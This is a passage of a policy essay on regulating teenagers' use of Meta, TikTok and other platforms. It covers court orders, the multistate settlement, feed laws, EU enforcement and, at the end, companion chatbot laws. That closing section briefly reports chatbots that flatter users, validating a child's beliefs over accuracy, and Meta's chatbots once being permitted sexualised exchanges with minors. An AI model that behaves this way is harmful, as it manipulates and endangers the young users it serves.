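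Another difficulty was that the judge had authority only over Meta. Teenagers in New Mexico use YouTube and TikTok more than Facebook or Instagram. An order that made only Instagram less appealing could send them to an app he couldn't regulate, and would hurt Meta's business while other companies remained free to use the same features. He noted that the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia had made their social media rules through legislation, and said lawmakers should handle industry-wide problems.

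The judge's reasoning leaves room for a request that sets a limit on harm and lets the company decide how to meet it, as environmental regulators often do with emissions. For Instagram, a court might cap the share of teenagers who report unwanted sexual advances in a week, as measured by an independent survey. The judge called New Mexico's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", an objection that wouldn't apply to such a cap. The First Amendment objection might still apply if Meta could comply only by showing people different posts.

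The judge did restrict the algorithms in one important respect. He considered recommendations that connect adults with adolescents to be the main source of exploitation on the platforms, and prohibited Meta from recommending any under-18's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it. Meta's software can still maximise engagement in New Mexico in other ways. The order also bars adults from messaging under-18s they aren't connected to, which is stricter than the partial block Instagram introduced in 2021.

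### Laws on addictive feeds

Lawmakers can regulate every platform at once rather than one firm at a time. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both signed in 2024, bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York's rule takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final regulations. Starting in January 2027, California's law also requires platforms to estimate users' ages.

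Broadly, both laws define a feed as addictive if it selects or orders posts using information about the user, with exceptions for things like searches and accounts the user has chosen to follow. The definition doesn't depend on what the software maximises. Tern would need a parent's consent to rank clips by how much they helped Maya's younger brother with his algebra, but might not need it to show every teenager the most argued-over clips in the country in the same order. Inspectors can check the definition easily because they need to know only what data goes in, but it doesn't separate harmful ranking objectives from useful ones.

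The usual alternative is a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows. In the 2020 election trial, adults with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram but saw more untrustworthy content. The laws would therefore probably reduce use, but the trial doesn't show whether a chronological feed would improve a 14-year-old's mental health.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the restriction on feeds as a whole. It reasoned that some algorithms may express a platform's own message while others only respond to users' behaviour, so a court would have to examine each algorithm. Individual platforms can still argue that the law violates their rights.

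The consent judgment takes a weaker approach. Teenagers get the personalised feed by default, but can switch to a non-personalised, chronological one. Fewer than 1% of teenagers turned on Instagram's break reminders when they were optional, and a feed that takes effort to find may be used no more than that. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, was more hopeful, and Bansal and Hendrix quote him as saying that the ability to turn off algorithmic feeds would help combat compulsive use.

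Many critics think Meta's settlement leaves the main problem in place. Meetali Jain, who directs Tech Justice Law, said the deal doesn't disrupt personalisation, which she considers the main driver of Meta's business (Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation likewise objects that the deal relies on access restrictions and optional features (*Meta settles in landmark child safety trial*). Swift and Dinzeo (2026) conclude that it could leave Meta's core recommendation business largely intact (*Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*). Meta says the agreement sets a new industry standard, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) promises "fundamental changes". The critics are right about ranking, because Meta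 can still maximise engagement in every feed that teenagers don't switch off. The attorney general has a better case on defaults and hours.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators more power over ranking. The largest platforms must assess whether their services endanger users' physical and mental well-being, then reduce the risks they find. The act lists changes to recommendation systems as one way to do so. These platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

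In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the EU's Digital Services Act. It criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission suggested that TikTok change its recommendation system, phase out infinite scroll and introduce effective breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them. It can reply before the Commission makes any final decision. The Commission opened an investigation into similar concerns about Facebook and Instagram in May 2024.

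### Like counts, notifications and endless scrolling

A court can more easily order changes to a feature that has little to do with what people post. The New Mexico judge found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications together made Meta's products "irresistibly compelling" for many adolescents. He restricted notifications and like counts, which he considered the least connected with content, but left autoplay and infinite scroll alone because they affect how users see posts.

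Under his order, Meta may not send notifications to under-18s between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on school days, except for urgent alerts and messages from people they are connected to. Like counts stay hidden unless a parent agrees to show them. He took many of these measures from Meta's proposals, and singled out its ideas on notifications as "compelling". Measures that Meta proposed are more likely to be workable, though a company choosing its own remedy has an obvious reason to offer the one that least affects its business.

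Courts have disagreed about whether a government can impose such rules. California's law would also have required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, but the federal appeals court that left its feed restrictions in place blocked this requirement. It held that the rule restricts speech based on its content, and that the state had less restrictive ways to protect children. A lower court had already blocked the law's limits on notifications. These decisions don't bind a New Mexico state court, but they show that the law is unsettled even for the features the judge thought safest to regulate.

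Because companies agree to settlements voluntarily, settlements can include measures that might not survive as laws, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The consent judgment requires the company to hide like counts by default and mute notifications during school hours. IAPP also notes that its terms are usually a little stronger than existing state laws.

Some lawyers see a serious defect in the settlement. Lawfare describes it as "jawboning", in which officials pressure a middleman to restrict speech that the First Amendment bars them from restricting directly. Keller, who studies internet law, calls such settlements an apparent work-around and points out that users, including children, have no meaningful opportunity to challenge them. The objection about users is stronger than the one about pressure on Meta, which had good lawyers and could have continued with the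 trial. Nobody in the negotiations argued for users such as a 17-year-old who wants to read political news at 1 a.m.

The consent judgment also requires Meta to ban cosmetic-surgery and extreme make-up filters for teenagers. This ends Zuckerberg's 2020 compromise, which only kept the filters out of the effects gallery. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that infinite scroll remains.

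The EU has also acted against a more direct way of rewarding use. TikTok Lite, a version of the app launched in France and Spain in 2024, gave people points for watching and liking videos, and they could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened a case that April. TikTok withdrew the scheme and promised not to bring it back, and in August the Commission made that promise legally binding across the EU. The scheme was new and easy to separate from the rest of the app, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly the Commission could change TikTok's main feed.

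### Limits on teenagers' time

New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined averages three hours a day. A teenager who used them for 108 minutes a day, the average in TikTok's own test of its app, would spend about 54 hours a month on them, so the limit would affect only much heavier users. Because the limit is monthly, someone could also use Instagram for nine hours a day for ten days before reaching it.

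The consent judgment is stricter on time limits. It allows two hours a day, or 60 hours in a 30-day month, and although the limit is a default, teenagers can't turn it off themselves. But it doesn't count messages or long videos. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the deal was weaker than what his state had obtained. His claim is doubtful for time limits, but New Mexico's ban on recommending teenagers to adults is a real advantage.

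The consent judgment also shuts teenagers out overnight, whereas New Mexico only silences notifications. Meta's own research found that more than 40% of weekly teenage users had at least one session between midnight and 4 a.m., so the block will affect a lot of use. Teenagers must also pause at 60 and 90 minutes, before they reach the limit. Experts interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thought many of the terms might limit use and unhealthy comparison with others, but that regulation might still be necessary.

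A daily time limit leaves the company free to pursue the same growth target in other ways. Suppose half of Tern's teenage users watch for 40 minutes a day and the other half for three hours, an average of 110 minutes. A two-hour limit cuts the heavy users to 120 minutes and the average to 80. If the recommendations team then makes the feed compelling enough to keep the lighter users watching for 100 minutes, the average returns to 110. The heavy users have more time for sleep, but the team has met its old target by keeping the lighter users watching longer. The limit affects a target for daily active users even less, because a user counts as active after a few seconds.

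These limits also depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager, because a 15-year-old whom the software takes for an adult will have none of the protections. The New Mexico judge called age verification the key to safety but ordered mainly the measures Meta had proposed, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". A federal children's privacy law restricts collecting data from under-13s, including data that might reveal their age, and many 13-year-olds have no identity document. The consent judgment gives Meta a year to distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults, and sets thresholds for accuracy.

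### If TikTok and YouTube follow

Meta's stricter limits apply only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent obligations. These rivals can do so through their own settlements, state or federal law, or verified voluntary compliance. Bansal and Hendrix report that a new competitor could undo the arrangement. An app would count as a competitor if it had at least 5 million teenage users who spent 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

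Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) defends the agreement by arguing that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. The states also want Meta's rivals included. In OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the harm "an industry-wide problem" and said he wouldn't be satisfied until the states had dealt with the whole industry.

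Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, called the deal a "Trojan horse" the day after it was announced. He told Hendrix that Meta was steering the country towards a form of self-regulation that companies can easily capture, and that the terms could keep out new platforms built on something other than engagement. The second concern is plausible, because age checks and audits cost small companies proportionally more. Lawrence stressed that this was an early reaction, and his criticisms don't show that teenagers would be safer if TikTok had no limits.

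TikTok then settled with Alabama in September. Keller reports that TikTok will pay the state $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company. Some of the terms copy Meta's wording, but Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak by comparison. If they are too weak to count as equivalent, they won't help trigger Meta's stricter limits.

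### Who gets to see the evidence

The New Mexico judge relied mainly on disclosure. He found that Meta had helped create the nuisance by failing to describe its risks clearly, which kept parents and teachers from protecting children. Meta must now show under-18s a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and show new teenage users an information screen every day for their first 30 days. The state can edit and approve both. The judge called such disclosure the best available response to the features he wouldn't regulate, including autoplay and infinite scroll.

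Information is a weak remedy for features the judge himself found "very difficult to stop" using, because a teenager can understand that she will lose sleep and still watch another clip. Banners are also easy to dismiss, though the information may help a parent who doesn't know about a setting.

The judge rejected New Mexico's request for a child safety monitor. He reasoned that a pollution monitor ordinarily checks known pollutants against set limits, but the state wanted one who would also choose the pollutants and set the limits. Instead, Meta must file a public compliance report every six months. It must also keep its research data open to qualified academics, and university oversight boards will decide who qualifies.

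One requirement does set a numerical target, which is that Meta must improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% by the end of the five years. This is at least measurable, but a detection rate doesn't show what children encounter.

The consent judgment gives an auditor access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor also sets or approves the metrics used to judge compliance. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute welcomed the independent check but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents won't be able to judge for themselves how safe the platforms are.

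The auditor's control over metrics matters because Meta's own measures have often made its platforms look safer than teenagers said they were. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer who testified in Oakland, wants Meta to be required to achieve results, with someone independent measuring what young people experience. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also argues that the settlement should be judged by whether it makes young people measurably safer. The auditor could choose metrics that show whether it does, but the settlement doesn't require Meta to reduce the harm to any particular level.

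In Europe, the largest platforms must commission yearly audits and publish the reports along with their own risk assessments, though they can remove confidential information. The rules require more public disclosure than the consent judgment does, but how much the public learns depends on what the companies remove.

Trials disclose information that compliance reports usually omit. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law says that companies' internal records can show how they "define acceptable trade-offs between safety, engagement, and revenue". Meta's settlement ended a trial that the court had expected to last until October, so the states did not present most of their planned testimony.

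### What the harm now costs

New Mexico's two awards come to $942 million. According to Meta's data, about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram each month in early 2024, so the company owes about $4,800 for each of them. An internal Meta document gave about $350 as the lifetime value of someone who joined Facebook at 13. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different apps and years. But if every state recovered as much per teenage user as New Mexico, Meta would almost certainly have lost money on those users.

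Keller calculates that the consent judgment pays each settling state's attorney general an average of about $235 million, or $333 million if rivals follow. New Mexico won about four times as much, despite having far fewer people than the average state. However, it risked losing at trial, and Meta can still appeal, whereas the settling states are guaranteed $12 billion in total.

The settlement costs Meta at most $1.71 billion a year for ten years, about 0.7% of its revenue at the rate it reported for mid-2026. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, puts it at roughly ten days of annual profit and says such a penalty doesn't change the company's calculation. Fortune (2026) reports that the states had argued penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta's lawyers may therefore have thought the settlement was worth paying to avoid that risk. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking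 Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, fairly points out that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups.

The way the payments work matters as much as the total. Meta owes the $12 billion regardless of how many teenagers its products harm in future, so as long as it keeps to the terms, it saves no money by making a launch safer. Taiwan's fine for each scam advertisement gave Meta a stronger reason to change. The contingent $5 billion depends on what TikTok, YouTube and Snap do, not on harm on Instagram. Keller says she has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors.

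The threat of further lawsuits keeps some pressure on Meta. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the consent judgment doesn't settle claims by individuals or school districts. The judgment also doesn't include anything like the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's growth.

### Companion chatbots

State laws on companion chatbots, which people use for continuing social or emotional conversation, deal mainly with disclosure and emergencies. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, also requires a plan for dealing with suicidal thoughts. For users known to be minors, it adds measures against sexually explicit material and a reminder every three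 hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

A reminder after three hours will reach very few users. OpenAI says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The few who talk to a chatbot for hours may be the ones most at risk, but if they rely on it emotionally, a reminder that it is software probably won't make them stop.

California came close to regulating the objective as well. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritise validating a child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, or engagement over the bill's safety requirements.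 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether.

He had a point about the wording, because any chatbot might foreseeably flatter somebody. A narrower law could regulate what developers do rather than everything a model might say. For example, it could ban developers from using session length or return visits as a reward signal for children's chatbots, which an inspector could check in the training records. Companies could still choose between finished models by how many people came back, as OpenAI reportedly did with its April 2025 update, so the law would also have to cover launch decisions.

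In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such an order doesn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots, which its internal rules had permitted until August 2025. He also barred adults from using the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with a child. Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get round its safety tools, and he was unimpressed that it then "expressed exasperated surprise" that they didn't use its chatbots as intended.
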